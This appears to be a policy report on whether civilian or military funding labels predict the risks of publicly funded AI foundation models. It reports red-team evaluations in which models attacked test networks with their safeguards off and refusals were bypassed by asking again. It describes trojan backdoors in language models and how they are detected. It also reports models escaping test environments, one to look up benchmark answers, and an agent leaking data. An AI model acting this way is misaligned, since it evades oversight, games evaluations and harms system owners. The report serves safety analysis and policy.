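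Gao and Ding measured how much each project's title and abstract resembled research on dual-use technology:

1. They gave each word a weight, which was higher if the word was common in that text and rare in others.
2. They calculated average weights for a set of papers about dual-use technology and for a set of ordinary papers matched by field and year.
3. They subtracted the second average from the first, which shows the words that distinguish dual-use research.
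4. They scored each Estonian project by how closely its own word weights matched that difference.

The score measures vocabulary, not the intentions of the scientists or their funders. For example, if "encryption" is much more common in the dual-use papers, a project that mentions encryption will get a higher score, even if its purpose is to protect medical records.

After 2014, the average dual-use score rose faster than before, and the change was clearer for the median project. Gao and Ding also tracked the share of projects with scores that only the top tenth had reached before 2014. That share grew 0.6 percentage points a year faster than its earlier trend, which put it about three points above that trend by 2019. Explicit language about war did not increase in the average project. It may have increased in larger ones, since the average weighted by funding rose in 2014, but that result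 is only weakly significant.

The finding fits the idea that scientists turned towards useful subjects such as computing and energy without calling their work military. Computer science had the largest increase of the eight fields Gao and Ding compared. But the study has only 20 yearly observations, and the changes are small. Gao and Ding describe them as associations, not effects of the war.

The increase in dual-use language may have another cause. Horizon 2020, the EU programme before Horizon Europe, also began in 2014, and Estonian researchers who applied for its grants would have changed their vocabulary to match its new themes and calls for proposals. Horizon 2020 also had a civil-only rule, so some of the increase may have come from projects that reviewers had approved as exclusively civil. Separating the records by funder would help to test this, but the published results combine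 them.

### China's attempt to remove the line

Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in China in 2015. The policy encourages the armed forces, companies and universities to share technology, people and facilities, so that money spent on civilian or military research benefits both.

If China's policy of military-civil fusion worked well, its military should have easy access to the country's best models. The evidence is mixed. ChatBIT, the Chinese military's research tool, began as an American model, and the military's interest in DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund, doesn't show that the policy gave it access. The Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors are better evidence that China's defence research organisations take part in open academic science, but the congressional investigation did not focus on foundation models.

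The United States has no policy of that name, yet more than half of Pentagon staff have used commercial models through GenAI.mil. That suggests the military can adopt models through contracts and downloads without a national strategy. A strategy may matter more for things that are hard to buy, such as skilled engineers or classified data, but public evidence on these is scarce.

### Should Europe keep the separation?

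Altmann and colleagues argue for keeping the civilian-only rule. They think science can help with problems such as climate change only if researchers from all countries take part and share the results, and that only purely civilian projects can guarantee this. They also expect military work to take money from civilian research, and the association of German university heads shares this worry. René Repasi, a member of the European Parliament responsible for part of the next programme, adds that dual-use projects bring secrecy, extra paperwork and limits on foreign researchers.

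The 2025 regulation supports Repasi's argument about foreign participation, since the first defence money under Horizon Europe came with nationality rules. The argument that a civil clause guarantees openness is weaker. CERN's convention still bars military work, but in 2023 its council decided not to renew agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes. DESY banned joint publications with scientists at sanctioned institutions while its principle of peaceful research was in force. Both decisions, which Altmann and colleagues criticise, show that governments and laboratories can restrict collaboration in civilian science for political reasons.

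Those who want to end the separation argue that it wastes useful knowledge. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission called for more research with both civil and military aims. That year Germany's Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation, which advises the federal government, proposed ending the division between civil and military research. Agence Europe reported that an expert group on EU research policy, led by the former Portuguese minister Manuel Heitor, advised "embracing dual use as inevitable". NATO's director of innovation, Nikos Loutas, told a Commission conference in 2025 that most innovation now comes from civilian companies and laboratories, and that Ukraine had shown how cheaply an army can adapt it.

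Loutas's point is right about foundation models, but it doesn't follow that Horizon Europe has to change. If armies can adapt civilian technology cheaply, they can do so after a civil-only project has published its results. Defence money can pay for the adaptation, and the Commission has proposed €131 billion for defence, security and space in the new competitiveness fund. Supporters of merging need to show that planning for military use from the start produces something better than adapting the results later.

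There is some evidence that dual-use funding helps start-ups. The US Air Force's open competitions, which let companies propose their own products, produced more innovation than its conventional awards. The European Innovation Council's dual-use funding is similar in that companies bring products they already hope to sell to civilians. A start-up selling one product in both markets also gains little from having to present itself as purely civilian to one funder and military to another.

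The evidence for extending dual-use funding to university research is weaker. The American productivity data do not show whether defence research pays off in the long run, and a university group doesn't usually need investors or a military customer. If a project has a planned military use from the start, export controls may also limit the group's access to foreign students and its freedom to publish, both of which it needs. The separate dual-use calls that EUA prefers would confine those limits to researchers who chose to accept them.

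For a foundation model, choosing between the two systems would mostly affect who can join the project and how it is run. Under the present rule, a publicly funded team can pretrain an open model for civilian purposes, and any army can then use it. Under the proposed rule, the same team could invite the army to help plan the model, but might have to turn away a Brazilian or Indian partner as a result.

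## Does a civilian or military label predict the risks that funding creates?

Rules that reserve research money for civilian work rest partly on the idea that military research is more dangerous. That is true of warheads, but for foundation models it depends on the kind of harm, because AI can do harm in several ways, each with its own causes.

### Five risks

Public money for foundation models could contribute to at least five kinds of harm:

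- Misuse by criminals or hostile states, who might use a model to break into a hospital's computers or to plan a biological attack.
- Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they don't notice or can't stop it.
- Surveillance, in which a government or company uses AI to track people on a scale that human watchers could not manage.
- Unlawful or mistaken use of force, in which soldiers or police attack the wrong people with an AI system's help.
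- Escalation between states, in which one country's AI, or another country's fear of it, makes a war more likely or more destructive.

These risks can overlap. If a hostile state uses a model to shut down a power station, the attack is misuse and may also start a war. But the risks arise under different conditions. Misuse requires an attacker with access to a capable model. Mistaken force requires someone to connect a model to a weapon, or to the people who choose targets. Loss of control depends on how much a system can do on its own and what its operators have connected it to.

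Force, like surveillance, is not only a military matter, since police can buy armed drones with money that counts as civilian.

### What does a grant add?

To judge a grant, a funder needs to know how much capability the grant would add beyond what would exist without it, who will get access to that capability, and which safeguards will apply to them.

Additionality is the hardest of these to estimate, as it was for DARPA's projects. Roughly, the risk a grant adds is the expected harm with the grant minus the expected harm without it. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster with existing models, and a grant funds a new public model that raises the chance to 2.1%. The grant has added 0.1 percentage points, even if attackers then switch entirely to the new model. The added risk can also be negative if the grant pays for research that makes attacks harder.

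Private companies spend so much more on foundation models than governments do that a general capability will usually arrive with or without government funding, and a grant mostly affects how soon. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's civilian science ministry, compares the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of closed models. The two performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

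If a public institute published an open model as good at hacking as the best closed ones, it would give attackers that ability roughly four to seven months early, assuming the gap between open and closed models stays the same. AISI isn't sure it will. A model no better than existing open ones would add almost nothing to the danger from hacking. OpenEuroLLM and GPT-NL have small budgets, so their models are probably no better than existing open ones.

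Access matters because, as ChatBIT showed, a developer can't control what people do with an open model. Its safeguards may also be weak from the start. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused AISI's hacking tasks only occasionally, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. An attempt to take over one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek, though DeepSeek did not get as far.

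Closed models can have stronger safeguards, but these don't block every harmful request either. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a test that used tricks to get round its training, up from 59% for an earlier model.

A science ministry can fund any combination of capability, access and safeguards, and so can a defence ministry.

### Hacking by models that nobody built as weapons

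Hacking is a good test of the label because armies, spies and criminals all want to do it, and AISI measures how well AI models can. AISI's hardest test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find.

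AISI reported the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that broke into the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
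| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Without human help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is therefore closer to the situation of someone who has the model without its usual limits, such as a thief who has stolen the weights or a government customer that has negotiated for fewer refusals. It doesn't show that a member of the public could use ChatGPT to break into a real company.

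AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to models that, without much human help, can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a general goal.

Progress has been quick. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier test, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

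According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements, such as better programming and working without supervision. If so, a civilian grant to improve a coding assistant also improves its ability to hack, and a funder who looked only at the grant's purpose would miss this.

Developers can reduce the skill on purpose. In October 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

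| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reduced its improvement over Kimi K3 by only about a sixth (9.5 of 57.2 points). Most of the gain came from the rest of the training, which fits AISI's view that hacking skill is largely a by-product.

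The risk a model release adds depends on what attackers can already download. Without the cuts to its training data, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model and given attackers a more capable option. With the cuts, it scored 4.7 points lower than DeepSeek's, so on this test the release added little. An attacker might restore some of the lost skill by fine-tuning the model on the missing material. Even so, a private company's decision about training data changed the risk, and a civilian or military budget label would not have reflected it.

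According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC reported in November that cyberattacks using AI had risen markedly since September. The attackers combine hacking software, some of it written for legitimate security testing, with cheap open models or closed ones accessed through illegal resellers. The FBI says that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these tools, Artex. The NCSC adds that the tools exploit familiar weaknesses and don't give typical attackers new abilities. But AI makes attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, so a funder who asked only whether a model enables new kinds of attack would underestimate the risk.

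The same skill helps defenders. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search its own research platform for mistakes, and found one that would have let attackers impersonate other users.

Much of the public evidence about loss of control also comes from models that no defence ministry paid to create. During security tests in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems outside the tests, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Most got in by basic means, such as using exposed passwords. Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. In July, AISI found data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network and began investigating an AI agent it was evaluating.

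Companies and AISI publish some of their incidents, while armed forces have good reasons to keep theirs secret, so outsiders can't tell whether civilian models are harder to control than military ones.

### Safety research with defence and intelligence money

Defence agencies have funded a good deal of work that makes AI safer for everyone, which would be surprising if a military label meant danger.

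DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*. Neural networks don't normally show the reasons for their answers, which is as much a problem for a doctor as for an officer. The agency's own description, Gunning and Aha's *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, mentions medicine, transport and finance as well as defence.

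One method that DARPA's reports describe is network dissection, which matches activity inside an image-recognition network with concepts that people recognise, according to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020). Among the other results, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) found that many AI agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle, failing when conditions changed. It also found that people formed badly mistaken ideas of how an AI system worked and were hard to talk out of them. This is a concern for anyone who plans to rely on a human check, whether in a hospital or a targeting cell.

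Explainable AI predates DARPA's work on it. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to 2004 and reports that it became popular among researchers after DARPA published its paper. Interest in a legal "right of explanation" was growing at about the same time, so it is uncertain how much DARPA contributed to the term's popularity.

DARPA has also paid for work on robustness, a model's ability to keep working when someone alters its inputs to fool it. Its GARD programme, which began in 2020, supported open-source testing tools. One was the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM had released in 2018 and GARD helped to extend.

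The best-documented example is TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. TrojAI dealt with trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. A trojan does nothing during normal testing and activates when a particular trigger appears in the input. For instance, an attacker could tamper with an intrusion detector's training data so that it ignores any network traffic containing a secret pattern.

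*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that the programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations often get models from others and can't see the training data. This applies equally to an intelligence agency with a commercial model and a hospital that has downloaded an open-weight one. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the programme from finding trojans to removing them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, ran a public leaderboard, and the programme shared test datasets with outside researchers.

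The research teams developed two main ways to find a trojan:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models. In large ones, the traces of a trojan become too faint to detect reliably.
- Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find the input that would set off a trojan. It needs much more computing but was arguably the more successful method, especially as models grew.

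Some results on language models were encouraging. In one experiment, researchers planted trojans and then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect from the model's internal activity when a trojan was active. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes' median score was 0.993. The average score was 0.865 when the model had learned to produce the malicious text at a random point after the trigger instead of immediately. The researchers already knew which trojans they were looking for, but someone inspecting another developer's model would not.

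Another experiment tested detectors on 12 language models whose trojans activated less reliably. Four detectors that had scored perfectly on the standard test gave widely varying results on these models, and the worst did little better than guessing. An attacker who can try many times doesn't need a trojan that works every time, and an unreliable one can be less conspicuous and need fewer poisoned examples. In an earlier round, with models that answered questions about a text, detectors lost very little accuracy on unreliable trojans.

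Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain that the model is clean. They call large language models a "security crisis" because the number of possible inputs makes the older detection methods impractical. Khlaaf and colleagues asked how well testing can catch sabotage from pretraining when commercial models are used in military systems. TrojAI's results show that testing cannot rule out such sabotage in a large language model.

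The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model acquires by accident. For example, an image classifier might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. Attackers can exploit these weaknesses too, and the same methods can help developers find and fix them.

Reese ran the programme for IARPA, so the report partly assesses his own work, but it openly describes what remains unsolved and notes that fewer outsiders took part than IARPA had hoped. Publishing the methods may also teach attackers about planting trojans. On balance, though, an intelligence agency's money has probably made models safer for civilians as well as for intelligence staff. Under a rule like Europe's, reviewers would have had to reject the same research if its stated aim had been to protect military systems.

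### Four programmes compared

Four imaginary programmes show how a civilian or military label can fail to predict risks. In the first, a science ministry trains a general language model on public supercomputers and publishes its weights. In the second, a health agency pays for a model that predicts how changes to a virus affect its behaviour, and lets only approved researchers use it. In the third, a defence ministry pays to connect a commercial model to secret intelligence and lists of possible targets. In the fourth, a defence research agency pays a university to study how to make models harder to fool, and the university publishes everything.

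The risk ratings below are judgments about what each programme adds.

| | Open general model | Restricted biology model | Classified adaptation | Published robustness research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Civilian | Civilian | Military | Military |
| What the money adds | Little, if equally good open models exist | Possibly a lot, in one field | Military use of an existing model | Better ways to test and protect models |
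| Who gets access | Anyone | Approved researchers | Staff with security clearance | Anyone |
| Safeguards | Users can remove them | Vetting and monitoring | Contract terms and military rules | Few needed |
| Misuse | Low | High if it leaks | Low, unless someone steals it | Probably reduced |
| Loss of control | Low | Low | Medium, if it can act by itself | Slightly reduced |
| Surveillance | Low to medium | Very low | High | Little change |
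| Unlawful or mistaken force | Low | Very low | High | Possibly reduced |
| Escalation | Low | Low, unless rivals suspect a weapons project | Medium to high | Low |

The two military programmes share almost nothing except the label. The classified adaptation has the highest ratings for surveillance, force and escalation, while the robustness research has some of the lowest ratings for every risk. Of the two civilian programmes, the biology model could be the more dangerous, although it is smaller and fewer people can use it. A specialised scientific model may have few paying customers, so public money is more likely to be the reason it exists. A private company would probably produce an equivalent to a general model within months.

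Small changes to a programme would alter these ratings but not its label. The risk of misuse would rise sharply if the science ministry's model were much better at hacking than any other open model, or if the health agency published its model's weights. The risk of mistaken force would nearly vanish if the defence ministry connected its model only to payroll records. If the defence agency classified the robustness research, hospitals would lose the benefit, and the military could use the findings to attack other countries' models instead of protecting everyone's.

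### When a military label does predict danger

One reason to think the label predicts risk is that almost nobody except a defence ministry pays to put a model into a missile or a targeting system, though a civilian funder may have paid for the model itself. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 examples from nine countries, from drones and robot submarines to software for commanders. The examples include ChatBIT and Defense Llama, both military adaptations of Meta's Llama.

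Most of the Pentagon's research and development money goes to building and upgrading systems. Not all of those systems are weapons, but military funding is much more likely than science agency funding to pay for work that is close to battlefield use. The military label therefore predicts the use of force fairly well for late-stage work, but poorly for university grants.

Military systems are also harder to check. Simmons-Edler and colleagues emphasise brittleness, the problem that Druce and colleagues found in DARPA's programme. A targeting model trained on images of many landscapes may still fail in the tropics if its makers test and tune it only for temperate Europe. A hospital can discover such a fault in its software through daily use, but an army may not discover it until its first battle. Secrecy makes this worse, because outside researchers can't test the system and may never hear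 that it failed. AI companies keep secrets too, but millions of customers use their products and can complain publicly.

Haste is a weaker reason to treat a military label as a warning, because private companies are racing too. The models that reached real systems during tests in summer 2026 came from commercial developers under competitive pressure. War does leave less time for checks, and Defense One blamed the speed of targeting for the missile strike on the school in Minab. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that governments may overestimate what AI weapons can do because they fear investing too little, and may even look for conflicts in which to test them.

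The label may affect the risk of rivalry most directly. A foreign government usually can't inspect a secret AI system, but it can read a public budget. A rival can infer something about American intentions from the Pentagon's request for $46 billion of AI infrastructure, even if the computers would be identical to those in a commercial data centre. The rival may respond by spending more, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that such investments can feed an arms race before anyone uses the weapons. They also describe how a system on patrol at a tense border might mistake warning shots for an attack and fire back, or advise soldiers to.

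Civilian labels don't prevent this reaction when rivals distrust them. US export rules limit the computing power Chinese companies can rent, whether their work is civilian or military. The White House has accused Moonshot, a private company, of using banned American chips to build Kimi K3. Martin reports that the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official has voiced concern about how advanced AI affects security, and the models that prompted this concern are mainly commercial.

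Simmons-Edler and colleagues would require extra oversight for any military system that meets two conditions, regardless of who paid for it. The system must depend on modern AI methods that can fail in ways peculiar to them, and it must contribute, with some autonomy, to decisions about using lethal force. A defence ministry's AI payroll assistant would fail the second condition, but a targeting tool that a company developed with only private investment would meet both once an army adopted it.

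The label is also more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If a defence ministry is paying to connect a model to a targeting system, there is good reason to worry about mistaken use of force. Funding from a science ministry is a weaker reason to relax, because an army can adapt the model later.

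## Which safeguards depend on the label, and could they follow risk instead?

Many AI rules cover civilian work but not military work, and a few do the reverse. Most depend on what people use a system for rather than who paid for it, so a budget label is only a rough guide to which rules apply.

### The EU AI Act's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for people who sell or use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and for developers of general-purpose models. It exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a company, according to *Article 2*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act.

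Lawmakers gave their reasons in a preamble, which the firm reproduces in *Recital 24*. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and lawmakers thought international law was a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The argument from international law is only partly convincing, because the law of war governs whom soldiers may attack but has no equivalent of the Act's duties to document a system and test it for bias.

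A lot depends on the word "exclusively". If an army and a supermarket chain buy the same recruitment software, the software isn't exclusively military, and the Act applies at least to the supermarket's use. National security is harder to separate from ordinary policing, which the Act covers. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, predicts legal uncertainty from this overlap. For example, an intelligence agency and a police force might use the same software to watch the same suspected bomber.

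Systems can also move from military to civilian use. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* cites the legal research group Lexify, which warns that the Act may not initially cover a system developed for military purposes. If a police force later buys the system, the Act applies from then on, but the developers had no duty under the Act to keep records during development.

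A general model can be on both sides of the line between civilian and military. The EU AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which adds parts such as an interface, as the European Commission explains in its guidance on AI agents. The military exclusion mentions only systems, while *Article 2* covers providers of general-purpose models separately. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a page by a company that sells compliance software, concludes that a developer keeps its duties for a model even when a customer runs it in a classified environment. That reading fits the Act's wording. The developer would have to document the model, but an army that connected it to a targeting system would have no duties under the Act.

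The Act also exempts AI that people develop and use only for scientific research, whoever funds it.

### Oversight on the military side

In the United States, civilian agencies follow AI guidance from the White House budget office, while "national security systems", which include military and intelligence networks, have separate rules. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered a separate AI policy for these systems that should match the civilian guidance "to the extent appropriate". It also ordered a classified annex and standard methods for testing military AI, and those methods may also be classified.

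Secrecy can also keep a known fault from being fixed for other users. An analyst who finds that a commercial model mistranslates Pashto in secret documents may be unable to tell the developer, so its civilian customers may keep using the faulty version.

Congress also divides oversight. Its armed services and intelligence committees oversee military and intelligence uses of AI, while other committees oversee the science agencies. If a science agency paid for an open model that the army later adapted, no single committee would normally follow the model from funding to military use.

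NSPM-11 also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from losing a tool during an operation. But the military and civilian versions of a model may come to differ, because a developer that discovers a flaw can fix the public version the same day, while the military version has to wait for approval.

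The military label adds one important safeguard, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before soldiers use them.

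The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber weapons, so an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's power grid would not need this review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that the Pentagon has not defined how much a model must change before the weapon needs a new review. This is a serious gap for any weapon that uses a commercial model, because developers release new versions every few months.

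NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit human judgment over the use of force.

### Disclosure and separation

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want universities and companies to restore the line themselves by disclosing military funding and affiliations and keeping civilian and military staff, models, computers and money apart. They argue that when a university mixes civilian and military AI research, security concerns start to affect what its scientists can publish, whom it can hire and which foreign partners it can have. Students may also end up doing classified work they never chose.

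Mixed use may also put civilians in physical danger. Under the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how this rule applies to data centres, models or the researchers who build them.

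One objection to separating civilian and military research is that the separation can't hold when both sides share a model. Even if a university put its military researchers in another building with their own budget, they could still use any open model that the civilian group published. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves describe the gap between civilian and military AI as unusually small.

The reply refutes the case for separating models, but not the case for separating people. A university can still let students refuse classified work and keep secrecy rules out of its civilian laboratories. Disclosing defence funding takes little effort and helps students choose a supervisor. But it would miss many military uses, since a laboratory that has never taken defence money has nothing to disclose when an army downloads its model.

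### Counting computation

Governments can instead regulate models by how much computation is used to train them. Developers can estimate this before training starts, and the measure doesn't depend on who funds the model.

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used a risk-based definition of a "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. This definition had little to do with the military, so a company's general chatbot could qualify, while a small model that the Pentagon had trained to recognise tanks would not.

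Because these dangers are hard to measure, the order set interim thresholds for reporting. Developers had to tell the government about models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They also had to report how they protected the model and the results of its safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

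The EU's AI Act set a lower general threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations. An H100 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of full speed would reach the threshold in about a month. Developers of such models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

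Apertus, the Swiss public model, reached roughly 63% of the EU's threshold, so a somewhat larger model trained on the same data would have crossed it.

A fixed computation threshold becomes a worse measure of risk as training methods improve and chips get cheaper. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. That is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the model would be just as dangerous. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation), which gives it some of the larger model's abilities with much less computation. Cheaper chips also let more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer unusual.

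The Act allows for some of this. The Commission can add a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests it is risky, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not risky. Both options require someone to judge what the model can do.

### Testing what a model can do

The United States has moved towards testing models. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a category of "covered frontier models" based on their hacking ability. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), officials will test models with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) will decide which ones qualify. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a military agency will decide the status of models that private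 investors paid for and that mostly civilians use.

Developers can choose whether to take part in the evaluation scheme. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government doesn't plan to publish the details, which only participating companies will know. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test, and it keeps useful information from attackers. But a public university can't tell whether its own model is close to the limit, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies equally.

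Capability tests measure the danger more directly than computation does, but a poor score may only mean that the testers didn't find the right instructions or tools. Testers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. For an open-weight model they should switch them off, because users can remove them.

A hacking test also doesn't measure other dangers, so a model that designed biological viruses could get the lowest possible score. Testers need a finished model, so a funder learns the result after spending most of the money, when it can still influence the model's release but not its training.

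### The precedent from biology

US policy on dangerous biology research also sorts projects by their content. In 2011, two H5N1 bird flu studies funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) caused alarm about "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger ability. In 2014, the government paused funding for some of this work on flu, SARS and MERS.

In 2017, the government replaced the pause with a review process. A federally funded project needed special review if officials "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. White House guidance covered every agency, so in principle the same experiment would face the same test whether the Pentagon or NIH funded it. In practice, only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, set up a review, according to the Congressional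 Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that, as of July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects to HHS for review. HHS accepted three after changes to the research and did not fund the fourth. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins on a related government list.

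The number might be small because few scientists propose such experiments, because some removed the risky part to avoid a review, or because officials missed cases. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so HHS couldn't be sure that it was seeing every project it should. It still had not fixed this by December 2025. The policy also left out private research, which one consulting firm estimates makes up about a quarter of US work on human pathogens.

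The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to start in May 2025. That month, Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and told officials to write new rules. In July 2026, they finished the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The new policy on life science research bans federal funding for projects that could seriously harm society and have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or helping it resist treatment. If a project only might produce one of these outcomes, a single independent body must review it first. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a change from a limited list of pathogens to a focus on consequences.

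The policy covers every federal agency that funds life sciences. Research critical to national security can get a faster review but is still subject to the rules. Scientists must stop work and report within 24 hours if an experiment may have become dangerous. They can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report dangerous research.

Any institution that takes federal life-science money must also look for and report risky research on its premises that others fund. An institution without federal money has no such duty, and according to the policy, stopping all private research of this kind would take a new law.

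The policy has drawbacks. Infectious disease experts told Infection Control Today in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept all previously flagged projects on hold until agencies wrote detailed guidance and set up the review body.

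The policy largely leaves out AI. It generally doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even designing new pathogens with software, but it applies if scientists plan to make one. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will watch the overlap between AI and biology. Waiting until someone enters a laboratory makes sense for a design that stays with its authors, but less for a model, because someone who copies the model can use it to make a pathogen in a country with no such policy.

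Biology proposals are also easier to review than AI proposals would be, because a virologist usually proposes a particular experiment on a particular virus, and reviewers can ask what might come out of it. A team that proposes to pretrain a general model can't list everything the model will be able to do, so an AI review would need to happen at least twice, before funding and before release.

### Conditions on grants and computing time

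Funders can carry out such a review without a new law, because they can attach conditions to their money. NIH already does this with its safety guidelines for genetic engineering. An institution that accepts NIH money for genetic engineering has to follow the guidelines in all its work of that kind, including projects that NIH doesn't fund.

A science ministry could make similar demands of a team that wants to pretrain a model:

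1. The team names the dangerous abilities that the model might plausibly gain, and who will test for them.
2. Before release, outside testers compare the finished model with the best open-weight models that people can already download.
3. If the new model is clearly better at something dangerous, the team delays publishing the weights or offers only online access.
4. The team protects the weights from theft until it has decided.

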